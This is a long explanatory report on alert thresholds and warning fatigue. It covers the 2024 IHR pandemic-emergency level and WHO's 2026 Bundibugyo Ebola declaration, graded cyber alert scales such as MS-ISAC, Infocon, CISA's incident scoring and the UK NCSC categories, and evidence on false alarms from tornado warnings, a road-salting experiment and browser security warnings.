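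In early 2024, the draft amendments still included a lower level, the "early action alert", which would have let the Director-General issue information and non-binding advice on an event that was not yet a PHEIC. Negotiators dropped it before the World Health Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June. They negotiated largely in closed sessions, so their reasons must be partly inferred. The alert would have added little legal power, because WHO could already publish outbreak notices and advice. It would still have attached an official label to a country, with the risk to trade and travel that had worried WHO in 2014.

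The higher level had more support because it addressed a problem that COVID-19 had exposed. WHO issued its highest legal alert on 30 January 2020, but many governments took drastic action only around 11 March, when Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic, a word that then had no legal standing in the treaty. States also needed a definite trigger for a scheme provided for in the separate Pandemic Agreement, which they were negotiating at the same time and adopted in May 2025. Under that scheme, participating manufacturers would offer WHO a share of their vaccines and drugs during a pandemic emergency, with a target of 20% of production.

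Under the amended IHR, a pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that a communicable disease causes and that meets four further conditions.

- The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
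- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

A high risk of the event is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so the Director-General does not have to wait until hospitals are full. But all four conditions must hold, which makes the threshold for a pandemic emergency much stricter than the one for a PHEIC. Since a pandemic emergency is a kind of PHEIC, most of the same IHR provisions apply to both.

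Adding the pandemic emergency level also made a PHEIC WHO's second-highest alert. The Director-General can now declare a PHEIC and say that the event is not a pandemic emergency, which should reduce the risk of overstating its severity. In that sense states did create an intermediate level, although it begins no earlier than the old PHEIC did.

### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared a PHEIC over Ebola in the DRC and Uganda. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic. Bundibugyo had caused only two known outbreaks before and had no approved vaccine or treatment. *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the WHO statement announcing the decision, reports eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri. In 2014 Chan had declared the West African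 epidemic an emergency after 1,711 confirmed and suspected cases.

Few cases had been confirmed, but WHO concluded that the outbreak was potentially much larger than the reported figures. Eight of the first 13 samples from various areas had tested positive, and at least four health workers had died of what looked like a haemorrhagic fever. Two travellers from the DRC with no apparent link to each other had also tested positive within 24 hours in Kampala, Uganda's capital. Few patients travel that far, so these two cases suggested many more in the DRC.

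Tedros was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee, as he noted in remarks that WHO (2026) published three days later. He relied on a paragraph of the treaty that tells the Director-General to consult the affected states and, if they agree that there is an emergency, to ask the committee for advice on recommendations. That procedure dates from 2005, and Chan could arguably have used it in 2014 if the West African governments had agreed, so the speed of the 2026 declaration owed more to the willingness of WHO and the two affected countries than to the new amendments.

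The Director-General saved about two days by acting on 17 May, before the committee met on 19 May. The committee agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC and not a pandemic emergency. Acting first removes an outside check from the initial decision, and a committee that disagreed afterwards would put the Director-General in an awkward position. But the evidence on 17 May was strong, and waiting would have added little to it.

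WHO also varied its advice by place. Its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) rates the risk as very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and neighbouring countries, and low for the rest of the world. WHO advised affected countries to isolate patients and screen departing travellers, neighbours to prepare laboratories and rapid response teams, and distant countries mainly to inform travellers and recognise imported cases. A single declaration can therefore carry graded advice, which does some of what extra alert levels are meant to do.

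A regional emergency like the one the United States had proposed exists outside the IHR. On 18 May the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared a "Public Health Emergency of Continental Security", according to *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The declaration gave no earlier warning, because it came a day after the PHEIC, but Africa CDC and WHO then ran a joint response plan.

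Keeping the outbreak below the top level did not prevent harsh reactions. WHO had advised every country against closing borders or restricting travel, but by 20 May the United States had barred citizens of the DRC and Uganda from entry, Anderson (2026) reported in *WHO* for Health Policy Watch. dpa-AFX's *Ebola Cases More Than Double In 3 Months In DR Congo* (2026) reported that Tedros was still complaining in November about blanket travel restrictions by some countries. Governments might have imposed these measures on the news of Ebola alone, but this is still evidence against expecting a milder official label to bring a milder reaction.

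### Fast declaration after late detection

Tedros acted two days after a laboratory confirmed the outbreak, but the virus had been spreading for much longer. The dates below from 24 April to 15 May come from a WHO outbreak notice (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The outbreak begins, according to WHO's later reading of genetic data |
| 30 March | Fear starts to spread in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area of Ituri, after a series of deaths |
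| 24 April | The first known patient, a health worker, falls ill |
| 5 May | WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness that has killed four health workers within four days |
| 15 May | The DRC declares an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus; Uganda confirms an imported case |
| 17 May | Tedros declares a PHEIC |

The February date comes from a WHO news conference that Bagalwa and Banchereau (2026) covered for the Associated Press in *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* describes a Red Cross report of the March deaths. These deaths are less certain evidence because, although the symptoms fit Ebola, nobody has proved that the virus caused the deaths. Even counted only from the first known patient, confirmation took three weeks.

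Several things made the outbreak hard to detect. Early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in Ituri, and fighting had displaced health workers along with other residents. The laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, tested 20 samples with a kit designed for the Zaire species of Ebola virus, and all were negative. Further samples had to go 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, where scientists had a test that could detect the Bundibugyo species.

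The negative results should not have reassured anyone about Bundibugyo, because the kit could not detect it. Such a test is negative whether or not the virus is present, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the result does not change the probability of infection. The symptoms and the deaths among health workers remained unexplained. A doctor who knew the limits of the kit would have had good reason to keep patients isolated and send samples to Kinshasa at once.

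The outbreak's growth rate gives a rough idea of how much each delay mattered. Confirmed cases in the DRC rose from 662 on 10 June (Zhang and colleagues) to 5,514 on 22 August (*Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, 2026, from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists), doubling about every 24 days. At that rate, an outbreak grows by 6% in the two days between confirmation and declaration, and ninefold in the 76 days from the end of February to 15 May.

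If WHO had instead used the lowest possible threshold, it would have declared an emergency on 5 May, the day it received the first alert. At the same growth rate, the outbreak would have been about 30% smaller then than on 17 May. This estimate is crude, because the summer's rise partly reflected better testing and early spread may have been slower. But whatever the exact rate, no threshold could have recovered the weeks before anyone reported anything to WHO.

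A threshold that low would also have produced many false alarms, because clusters of unexplained fever and death are common in a poor region at war and few of them are Ebola. A low threshold is better used earlier, when a clinician decides whether to isolate a patient and send a sample for a broader test. Isolating and testing a patient costs very little compared with declaring an international emergency. WHO took a similar approach in its recommendations of 22 May, which called for affected countries to investigate every alert within 24 hours and actively search for clusters of unexplained deaths.

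The blame for the late detection is in dispute. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' surveillance but does not replace it, and blamed the conflict and the wrong type of test. Africa CDC criticised local health workers for not suspecting Ebola sooner. *The cost of blind spots* argues that the closure of the US Agency for International Development in 2025 had weakened outbreak detection. Tedros declined to link the delay to funding alone. The unsuitable test is the best-documented cause, but it explains only the delay in the days after someone took samples. Funding may well have affected detection in the weeks before that.

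### The outbreak after the declaration

At its second meeting, on 18 August, the Emergency Committee advised that the epidemic was still a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Tedros accepted this advice, and he issued new recommendations on 24 August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee described the epidemic's rapid growth in the DRC as a grave concern. In September, a team from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the response had missed its targets for case alerts, contact tracing, testing, isolation and safe burials. Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease*, call it the second-largest Ebola outbreak in history.

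WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in eight provinces by 17 November. The committee met again that day, and Tedros kept the PHEIC in place. Cases were now doubling about every 80 days. Health workers had brought most of the early centres of the outbreak under control, and more than two dozen laboratories could test for the virus, up from two at the start. But 452 of the 720 people who had died in the previous three weeks died outside treatment centres, which suggests that responders were still finding many infections too late. At the end of November, the totals were more than 12,200 cases and 6,000 deaths, according to *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment and prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks* (2026), a Reuters report.

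Uganda did far better than the DRC under the same declaration, with 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them imported, and two deaths. WHO and Africa CDC declared its outbreak over on 27 August (Xinhua, *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda*, 2026). The PHEIC declaration cannot explain how Uganda found its first case, because laboratory staff confirmed that case two days earlier. Uganda also started with a smaller problem and had no comparable war in the affected area, so comparing it with the DRC does not isolate the effect of early detection.

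Kenya is a better example of what an alert can do for a country the disease has not yet reached. It had prepared for months before confirming its first case on 6 October, and by then had screened more than 652,000 travellers and trained about 5,000 health workers, according to allAfrica's *Kenya Begins 42-Day Countdown Towards Ebola-Free Status After Discharging Last Patient* (2026). The patient who brought the disease into Kenya still infected eight people, four of them health workers. Officials traced 135 contacts and found no wider spread. Outbreaks in neighbouring countries might have prompted these preparations without a PHEIC, but Kenya had nearly five months after the declaration to make them.

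## Graded cyber alert levels and what each level is tied to

States and experts argued for almost a decade over adding one level to the PHEIC, but cyber security agencies have long used scales with four, five or six levels. Some of these scales rate the general danger to networks, and others rate individual incidents. Extra levels are worth having only if people do something different at each one. It also matters whether outsiders can check how an agency picks a level, and whether the agency has a rule for lowering it.

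### The five colours of MS-ISAC

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) helps US state and local governments share information about cyber attacks. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, hosts it and publishes its alert level, which has five colours. DIGISTOR, a company that sells encrypted storage drives, gives the formula behind the level:

severity = (criticality + lethality) − (system countermeasures + network countermeasures)

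Each of the four terms gets a value from 1 to 5. Criticality is the importance of the target, from 1 for a home user to 5 for a core service such as a critical router. Lethality is how likely an attack is to do damage. Countermeasures are the protections on the computers themselves or on the network around them. The table's score bands come from DIGISTOR, and its conditions and actions come from the Center for Internet Security's *Alert Level Information*.

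| Level | Score | Condition | Some of the recommended actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (low) | −8 to −5 | No known campaigns against state and local governments | Patch software on the usual schedule |
| Blue (guarded) | −4 to −2 | Credible intelligence of opportunistic attacks | Check backups and systems exposed to the internet |
| Yellow (elevated) | −1 to 2 | Capable attackers are targeting specific governments | Search networks for intruders, restrict risky access |
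| Orange (high) | 3 to 5 | Attacks have a widespread impact | Assemble a crisis team, isolate affected systems |
| Red (severe) | 6 to 8 | A coordinated, large-scale attack is under way | Take non-essential systems offline or run them at a minimum |

Suppose attackers can break into the server that checks passwords for a whole state government. Its criticality is 5, and damage is likely enough for a lethality of 4. System countermeasures rate 1 because no patch is available, and network countermeasures rate 2 because the firewall is partly effective. The score is (5 + 4) − (1 + 2) = 6, which is red. If a patch and better filtering later raise both countermeasures to 4, the score falls to 1, which is yellow. The alert level can therefore come down as defences improve, even if the attackers keep trying.

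Green is hard to reach, however. The mildest possible threat to a home user scores 1 + 1. If both countermeasures are average, at 3 each, the result is −4, which is blue. Of the 625 possible combinations, 313 give yellow and only 35 give green.

The formula also rates one threat at a time, while the published level describes the overall danger. DIGISTOR gives no method for combining the ratings of the many flaws that attackers may be exploiting in the same month. The Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *MS-ISAC Current Threat Level* attributes the level to "a threat severity formula", but the Center for Internet Security's page describes each level only in words. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the published level.

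The level moves in both directions. The Center for Internet Security lowered it to green on 8 January 2025, but it was blue in February 2026 and yellow by late November. The center's *Cybersecurity Threats* gives the reasons for yellow. In the third quarter of 2026, its analysts published 43 security advisories, 12 of them on flaws that attackers were already exploiting. State and local governments had reported more incidents, and Iran had targeted control devices in the water sector.

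Quarterly reviews are too slow to warn of a new attack. MS-ISAC's *Cyber Threat Alert* (2026), dated 5 February, based its blue level on the last quarter of 2025, so an attack at the start of October could have taken four months to affect the level. The separate advisories are more useful as alerts because each covers particular software that an administrator can patch.

The advice attached to the level hardly changed either. At green, blue and yellow, the notices all recommended installing patches, updating antivirus software daily and training staff to be careful with attachments and links. The Center's full list of actions differs by level, but a town's only IT officer could easily read the notice without learning that yellow calls for a search for intruders.

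The same colour can also mean different things in different states. In Washington State, WaTech's *Cybersecurity threat level* lists a critical flaw that nobody has yet exploited as an example of blue, and advises patching it in the next regular cycle. The New Hampshire Department of Information Technology's *Cyber Security Alert Level* defines the colours by observed activity and damage, so the same flaw would leave the level at green. Two state bodies jointly set New Hampshire's level. The Center for Internet Security's *HSIN Cyber Alert Map* instructs users to change a state's level by choosing a new one from a menu and typing in details.

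MS-ISAC also lost its federal funding in September 2025. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center*, its members now pay for it, and a board of member volunteers governs it until the members agree on a permanent structure. The alert level still exists, but it now depends on an organisation that many small towns may not be able to afford to join.

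### Infocon

The SANS Internet Storm Center, a monitoring group attached to a security training company, runs a simpler scale called Infocon, which covers the internet as a whole instead of particular countries or companies. Adam Swanger, the group's web developer, lists four levels in everyday use. Green is normal, yellow means a significant new threat, orange means a major disruption is imminent, and red means a large part of the internet has lost its connections.

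The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Infocon* includes a public scoring list, on which 6 points move the level to yellow and 10 move it to orange. The list would give 8 points, or yellow, to Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's computers (2 points), and they were already doing so (2). It affected up-to-date software (1) that was widely deployed (1), it was easy to exploit (1), and sample attack code was public (1).

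Before a patch existed, the score would have been 2 points higher, enough for an orange alert. But the list also takes off one point each for a vendor's advisory with a decent workaround, for detection rules and for wide press coverage, which could bring the 8 down to 5, below yellow. The group announced its choice of yellow in *Infocon Raised to Yellow for #Log4Shell / #Log4j2 Vulnerablity*. Scoring by a public rule still takes judgement, but critics can identify exactly which points they would score differently. The deduction for press coverage is sensible, because an alert adds little once the news is widely known.

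Infocon comes down quickly because it measures change. Once a computer worm stops reaching new machines, the group no longer expects it to disrupt connections, however much traffic it still produces. A danger that stays high is therefore eventually treated as normal, whereas a CUSUM score would keep climbing as long as counts stayed well above the usual level. The group tries to keep each new level for at least 24 hours, and the yellow periods with listed start and end dates lasted between two and seven days.

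At yellow, the SANS Internet Storm Center's Infocon system advises users to take immediate, specific action against a named threat. The definitions of orange and red describe how badly the internet is working but include no further advice for users. The center's partial history lists 26 yellow alerts between 2002 and 2017, with five in the second half of 2005 but only seven after 2010. Infocon was still in use in August 2026, when the center displayed it at green.

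### How the United States scores incidents

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rates single incidents with its National Cyber Incident Scoring System. Analysts score eight factors:

- how far the incident disrupts the victim's services
- what the attackers have been seen doing
- where in the network they did it
- who they appear to be
- what information the victim has lost
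- how hard recovery will be
- how much other sectors depend on the victim
- what the potential impact is

Government departments report what they know, but CISA staff assess the attackers, the dependence of other sectors and the potential impact, according to the agency's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. CISA promises to send the department a rating within an hour of its report.

The Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, describes the calculation as a weighted average that gives a score from 0 to 100. Each factor's score is multiplied by its weight, and the results are added. Suppose there were only three factors, and an incident scored 90 for disruption, 50 for lost information and 10 for difficulty of recovery. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the total would be 45 + 15 + 2 = 62. Swapping the first and last weights would lower it to 18 + 15 + 5 = 38.

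The weights therefore matter a great deal, and outsiders don't know them. The NCCIC, the CISA centre that handled incidents, published a calculator called the *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, but its settings are "notional" and differ from the ones the centre used. Users can learn the method from it but can't check the score of a real incident.

The resulting priorities match the Cyber Incident Severity Schema, a scale from 0 to 5 that all federal agencies share. The Obama administration published it in July 2016 with a directive on responding to cyber incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) calls an incident at level 3 or above "significant", meaning it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to, for example, national security, the economy or public health. Officials can base a rating on credible reports of a threat, before any damage occurs.

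When an incident reaches Level 3, the Federal Bureau of Investigation leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security helps protect the victim and others at risk, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. These agencies form a Unified Coordination Group with relevant state governments, companies and foreign partners, and they follow special procedures for adding staff. An interagency group chaired by the National Security Council coordinates policy.

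The fact sheet adds no further procedure at levels 4 and 5, or when an incident moves from level 1 to level 2. For coordination, the six-level scale therefore works like a yes-or-no rule, although the other levels still help officials judge urgency. Outsiders can roughly apply the written definition. For example, in Federal Times' *White House issues cyber response policy*, former White House official Nathaniel Gleicher put the theft and leak of the Democratic National Committee's emails at about level 3.

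The directive also sets a rule for standing down. A coordination group dissolves when the special procedures are no longer needed, or when a single agency can manage what remains. In April 2021 the White House stood down the groups it had formed for two large attacks, through SolarWinds software and on Microsoft Exchange servers. Officials explained that many more organisations had installed patches and that the number of victims had fallen. The directive sets no number of patches or victims at which a group must dissolve, but people outside government could still follow the officials' reasoning.

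The national plan that puts the directive into practice dates from 2016. CISA issued a draft revision for public comment, *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), and then lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Scoring an incident within an hour requires available analysts, so cuts this large could weaken the system even if its rules stay the same.

### The British categories

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts incidents into six categories, and the category affects who takes charge. Ministers and the Cabinet Office lead in Category 1, the most serious, which is a national cyber emergency. According to Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*, law enforcement leads in Category 5, which covers attacks on small organisations, and local police lead in Category 6, which covers attacks on individuals.

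The top three categories together count as "nationally significant". The law firm Slaughter and May describes Category 2, "highly significant", as covering incidents with a serious impact on central government or essential services, among others. The NCSC publishes incident counts for each year to the end of August.

| Year to August | Incidents that needed NCSC support | Nationally significant | Share |
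|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* gives the figures for 2025 and the 89 for the year before, and ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives those for 2026. CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week* reported that 18 of the 204 in 2025 were highly significant.

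Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in one year and fell by 61% in the next, while total reports to the NCSC rose slightly, from 1,727 to 1,831. Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, because a yearly count of about 200 independent events would normally vary by only about 14. Attackers may have changed their targets, or a few widely shared flaws may have produced many related incidents in 2025. NCSC staff may also have drawn the boundary between Categories 3 and 4 differently. The category definitions are public but rely on words such as "serious" and "considerable", so outsiders can't tell from the counts which explanation is right.

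General alert levels need a rule for when to lower them more than incident ratings do, because work on an incident eventually finishes and a general level has no such natural end.

### Alerts that stay up

The US government introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert in March 2002, with the same five colours and labels that MS-ISAC uses. In nine years it never fell to green or blue. It moved between yellow and orange and reached red only in August 2006, for flights from Britain, after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. The alert for air travel then stayed at orange until the government abolished the scale in April 2011.

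There was no published test for lowering the colour, and officials had little reason to lower it on their own initiative. The public would blame them if they lowered it and an attack followed, whereas police forces and airports paid for the extra precautions while it stayed at yellow or orange. The officials' own cost–loss ratio was therefore much lower than the country's.

The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, issues alerts only for credible threats, and each alert lapses on a set date unless officials extend it. The threshold was high enough that the Department of Homeland Security issued no alerts in the first four years. In December 2015 it added a weaker notice, the bulletin, for general trends that did not justify an alert.

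Bulletins also expire, usually after several months. For years officials replaced most of them with new ones, so a warning can become nearly permanent despite its expiry date. But officials let the series lapse in November 2023 and issued no new bulletin until June 2025, when the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. That bulletin expired in September 2025.

In February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, CISA issued "Shields Up", a call for greater vigilance that had no levels or expiry date. CISA asked every American organisation to require more than a password for remote access, patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, test its backups and name a crisis team. It also asked company leaders to lower their thresholds for reporting suspicious activity to senior managers and the government.

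Officials did not end the call, even though the large attacks they had feared on American infrastructure did not follow. In June 2022 Jen Easterly, CISA's director, and Chris Inglis, the national cyber director, wrote that "Shields Up" was the new normal. In November 2023 CISA started a second campaign, "Shields Ready", about long-term preparation, without declaring the first one over.

Most of what CISA asked for was good practice at any time, so continuing it did little harm. But the request to report more minor suspicions takes up staff time every day and produces more false alarms. Once the heightened state became normal, CISA also had no higher level to move to if the danger increased. Britain's NCSC had raised its own warning over Ukraine, and in July 2022 it issued guidance on avoiding staff exhaustion during a long period of heightened threat.

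Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handled the end of an alert better. On 12 January 2022, about a month after giving Log4Shell its highest warning level, red, it lowered the level to yellow. Myra Security's *Log4J vulnerability* (2022) reported that the office still recommended closer monitoring for anomalies, and the University of Freiburg's *log4j* passed on the warning that attackers might use undetected infections in the following weeks and months. The office could lower the level without claiming that the danger was over, because its advice still covered the remaining risk.

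*A tiered framework for cyber threat levels* sets out the security company Mandiant's three-stage scale for single organisations. Each stage comes with measures that an organisation can introduce and later withdraw as its risk changes. Defenders who know beforehand which measures are temporary can drop those and keep the rest.

### Whether defenders respond to a change of level

There is very little evidence that a change of colour alters what defenders do. A reader commenting on a Log4Shell post by Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute said he had learned of the flaw from the change in Infocon, and thought he would otherwise have found out much later that day. A few hours can matter when attackers are already scanning for vulnerable machines, but this is one anecdote from someone who already followed the scale. He added that he did not miss the days when the level changed often.

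The Center for Internet Security and the SANS Internet Storm Center explain their alert scales without reporting whether organisations patch faster after the level rises. This would be hard to study because the level usually rises just as news of a serious flaw spreads, and many administrators would act on the news anyway. Researchers would need to compare organisations that saw the new level with similar ones that saw only the news.

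An interim federal plan, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2010), devoted an appendix to a National Cyber Risk Alert Level System. CISA was still working on how to design such a system in 2023. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee (2023), a panel of outside experts, had been asked what criteria a national cyber alert should use, whether hurricane and terrorism alerts offered any lessons, and how CISA could measure whether a new system worked.

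## Warning fatigue and the evidence for it

Network administrators who see an alert level rise may do nothing because they have already seen too many alerts. Warning fatigue is a weaker response to warnings caused by earlier ones that were false, frequent or without consequence. People use the term for three different processes:

- habituation, in which someone who sees the same kind of warning every day stops noticing it, even if every warning is correct
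- lost belief, in which someone notices a warning but doubts it, because earlier ones from the same source proved false
- reluctance to warn, in which officials who faced criticism for an earlier alarm want stronger evidence before they raise another

Redesigning a warning may help computer users who no longer notice it, but it won't persuade a family that has already sheltered in the basement for four false alarms. Improving how the public responds to warnings won't help if officials never issue them.

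### False alarms and tornado casualties

The largest body of evidence on whether people stop believing warnings after false alarms concerns US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. The local false alarm ratio is the share of an area's warnings that prove false, or one minus the predictive value.

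Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The effect appeared whichever area and period they used to calculate the ratio.

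But they did not observe what anyone did when the sirens sounded. More people may have died in those areas because residents ignored warnings, but the areas could also differ in ways the statistics missed. Hills and darkness, for example, might make a storm harder for forecasters to judge and for residents to see coming. A few violent storms also account for most tornado deaths. From 2014 to 2023, the three strongest of the six categories made up less than 2.5% of tornadoes but caused about three-quarters of deaths.

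*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) drew on 804 phone interviews about what people had actually done when their county had a tornado or tornado warning. The interviews covered 17 counties between 2008 and 2010, and each took place within a month of the event. After accounting for age, children, family emergency plans and other factors, the researchers found that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. They estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio lowered the odds of taking any action by about 18%, which would reduce an 80% chance of acting to 77%. The same increase lowered the odds of taking shelter, compared with doing nothing, by about 39%.

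This result is less secure than the 804 interviews might suggest. The response rate was only 11%, and because everyone in a county shares the same false alarm ratio, the study compares at most 17 different ratios. The ratios also covered the year of the event, so a correct warning lowered a county's ratio just when its residents had a real tornado to shelter from. That could produce part of the effect even if nobody had lost trust in warnings. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution.

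They also asked people to rate how common false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10. 65% answered 1 or 2, although most areas had false alarm ratios above 50%, and their answers did not predict whether they took action. In the story of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers stop responding because they notice the false alarms. If false alarms did make these residents less responsive, it was apparently for some other reason.

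### Why the tornado studies disagree

In a survey reported in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and found no sign that false alarms made people complacent.

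| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Response where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official records | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official records | Reported action after a recent event | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | People's own impressions | Reported action after a recent event | No clear difference |
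| Ripberger and colleagues | People's own impressions | Stated response to a hypothetical warning | Less action, through lower trust |
| Lim and colleagues | Official records | Reported action after a past warning | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | People's own impressions | Reported action after a past warning | Slightly more action |

Studies disagree partly because some use official records of false alarms and others use people's impressions. Lim and colleagues found practically no correlation between the two. On average, their respondents thought 39% of local warnings were false, while the records for their counties showed about 87%. A survey of impressions therefore can't confirm or refute a finding based on records.

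People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, while 35% described a warning given without good reason, and some of them mentioned lies. Another 7% described siren tests and malfunctions. People's experience of a warning can also differ from its official result. A warning officially counts as a success if a tornado strikes anywhere in the warned area, but a family on the other side of the area who saw only rain may remember it as false. When the tornado strikes just outside the area, a family who heard it pass may be grateful for the warning, even though it officially counts as a failure.

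The southeastern survey was also poorly suited to detecting an effect of the official ratio. About 30% of its respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false, and most of the others lived in counties with very high ratios. If belief falls mainly as the ratio rises from, say, 40% to 70%, a comparison of counties at 80% and 100% would miss the decline.

People who perceived more false alarms took slightly more action, perhaps because taking action made them remember more of the false alarms. Someone who spent an hour in a shelter with their children is more likely to remember that no tornado came than someone who ignored the warning.

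Respondents in the southeast also reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger. Most (58%) agreed that after false alarms they were more likely to listen to warnings and follow directions, though 38% agreed that they would second-guess them. These answers describe imagined behaviour, and may be skewed because people tend to describe themselves as sensible.

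People may fail to respond to a warning for reasons other than fatigue. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck southern Georgia on the same day in January 2017. The survivors had followed the threat and tried to respond, but many had no safe place to go. Of the 16 people the tornadoes killed, 11 died in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. Those who died may have behaved differently from the people interviewed. Still, if officials assume that people who stayed at home had stopped believing warnings, they may spend money on better messages when residents need a shelter.

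The tornado evidence as a whole makes it plausible that false alarms reduce people's response to warnings, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Demuth and colleagues also cite a 2016 study led by Michael Lindell that found no effect of false alarms on people's intentions to shelter. Only an experiment can vary the false alarm ratio while keeping everything else the same.

### An experiment with icy roads

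LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, ran such an experiment with students at the University of Washington. Each student played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided on 60 successive winter nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so under the cost–loss rule the manager should salt when the probability of freezing exceeds 20%. A computer aid advised the students, using different thresholds for different groups. The analysis covered 354 students, including a control group that received no advice.

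| Probability of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | Share of that advice that proved false | Freezing nights missed, of 18 | Students' trust, from 1 to 6 | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

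Trust was lower where false alarms were more common, as in the fable. Decisions were worst in the group whose aid advised salting at 10%, which had the most false alarms. But LeClerc also tested whether raising the threshold from 20% to 30% would make students follow the advice more closely, and found no significant difference in their trust, compliance or decisions. This directly tests Roulston and Smith's argument that forecasters should set their threshold above C/L so that people keep believing them, and gives it little support.

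Telling students the probability of freezing along with the advice worked much better. With the threshold at 20%, it reduced the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. Perfect use of the advice would have cost $920, so adding the probability removed nearly half of the avoidable cost. Students who saw the probability also followed the advice more often. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) published the experiment, with the same conclusions, in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*.

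The students made 60 quick decisions for small cash prizes, which is very different from deciding whether to leave home before a hurricane. The false alarm ratios ranged only from 53% to 68%, so a larger cut might have had more effect.

### Habituation to warnings on a screen

Browser warnings appear far more often than tornado warnings, and software can record every response to them. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, used data on more than 25 million warnings in Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome. Users continued past 10% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and 25% of Chrome's. They were less careful with SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that a connection is secure. They continued past 33% of these in Firefox and 70% in Chrome, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*.

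These figures contradict the common belief that everyone clicks through every warning. The same Chrome users heeded most warnings of one type and ignored most of another, so frequent warnings had not simply made them careless. Many SSL warnings result from harmless mistakes by website operators, and continuing past one may be sensible. The study did not establish which warnings were correct, so it cannot separate sensible decisions from inattention. It also compared types of warning and browser, so it doesn't show whether a person pays less attention to the hundredth warning than to the first.

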